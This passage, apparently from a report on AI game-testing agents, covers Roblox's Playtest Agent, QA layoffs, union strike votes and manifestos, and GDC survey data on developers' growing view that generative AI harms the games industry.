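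Smaller developers may get test agents from the platforms they build on. Takahashi (2026), in *Roblox shows off Playtest Agent for Roblox devs to test games*, reports that Roblox has announced an agent for developers on its platform, with support for multiplayer tests. An agent provided by the platform could matter more for adoption than another research system, because most small teams can't build their own.

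### Objections from developers and testers

Testers' most obvious worry is losing their jobs. PC Gamer commented that Square Enix would find it hard to reach its target without laying off most of its QA workers. Video Games Chronicle cites a former senior tester at Respawn, an EA studio, who was among about 100 people laid off in 2025. He believes he lost his job partly because AI had started to review and summarize feedback from playtesters, which had been part of his work.

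That is one person's account, and it concerns summaries rather than agents that play games. Total job losses don't settle the question either. Business Today's *GTA 6 could be a gaming blockbuster* cites a count of 13,085 jobs lost at 180 companies in 2026, but it doesn't say how many were in testing or what caused the cuts. The Week's *How AI is warping the video game industry* puts the losses from 2022 to the end of 2025 at about 45,000, many of them before language models could test a game.

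Companies reply that the tools help testers rather than replace them. Modl.ai's founder, Christoffer Holmgård, calls his product a "force multiplier" for testers, and Aramaki says Square Enix wants its developers to have more time for creative work. Maniar and Banatt also hope people will spend less time checking that quests work and more time improving the game.

It is unclear from these replies how many testers a studio would keep. If agents took over 70 per cent of the working hours, total testing would have to grow to 3.3 times its current level to keep the same number of testers busy. Some growth is likely, since EA's testing workload increases with every *Battlefield* game, but no company in the table has promised to keep its testing staff.

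Testers are trying to get such promises through their unions. *We are not going away* (Kerr, 2026) reports that Activision's QA workers voted to authorize a strike after two years of contract talks. Their demands include higher wages and protections against generative AI. The vote came shortly before the release of a new *Call of Duty* game, and *With Call Of Duty Release Near And No Union Contract In Sight* (Grayson, 2026) quotes a warning that there could be more bugs, server problems and missing features without QA.

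A month later, six European unions said in a manifesto that generative AI is already harming workers and games (IWGB Game Workers, *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry*, 2026). They also asked players to support games made without it (Parker, *Video Game Union Manifesto Calls On Consumers*, 2026). The manifesto defines generative AI as systems that produce text, pictures, video or music from limited inputs. That definition excludes EA's helicopter pilot but arguably covers a tester built on Gemini, even though players would never see anything the tester produced.

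Developers in general increasingly think generative AI is harming the games industry. The Game Developers Conference surveyed over 2,300 people for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. It found that 52 per cent thought generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry and 7 per cent a positive one. The negative share was 30 per cent a year earlier and 18 per cent the year before that.

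| Group in the 2026 survey | Share who see a negative effect |
|---|---:|
| Visual and technical artists | 64% |
| Designers and writers | 63% |
| Programmers | 59% |
| All respondents | 52% |

GDC warns that changes to the survey make it difficult to compare years, so part of the increase may come from who answered. 80 Level adds that just over half of the respondents were in the United States. A larger problem for judging test agents is that the survey asked about generative AI as a whole. People who use generative AI mostly use it for research and brainstorming, and someone who objects to AI art may still accept an agent that checks for missing walls.

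The people who decide to buy AI tools may also know them from other kinds of work. TechSpot reports that 30 per cent of respondents at game studios used generative AI, compared with 58 per cent at publishers and at support and marketing companies. Video Games Chronicle mentions that EA staff reportedly struggled to follow management's demand to use AI for almost everything, including QA.

Critics also object that studios will lose human judgement along with the jobs. Supporters of automation say that testing is often repetitive and boring, while critics say that people are better at spotting and describing anomalies. Both can be right, since a tester doing a dull check of something else may notice that a platform feels too easy to reach. If an agent takes over that check, the studio loses this chance to spot the problem unless the agent also detects it.

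Junior testers also learn what a game is supposed to feel like, and some move on to better-paid creative jobs. According to The Week, layoffs and the lack of job openings have already hit junior staff hardest. A studio that hires no new testers can rely on its experienced ones to review an agent's reports for a few years, but will have trouble replacing them when they leave.
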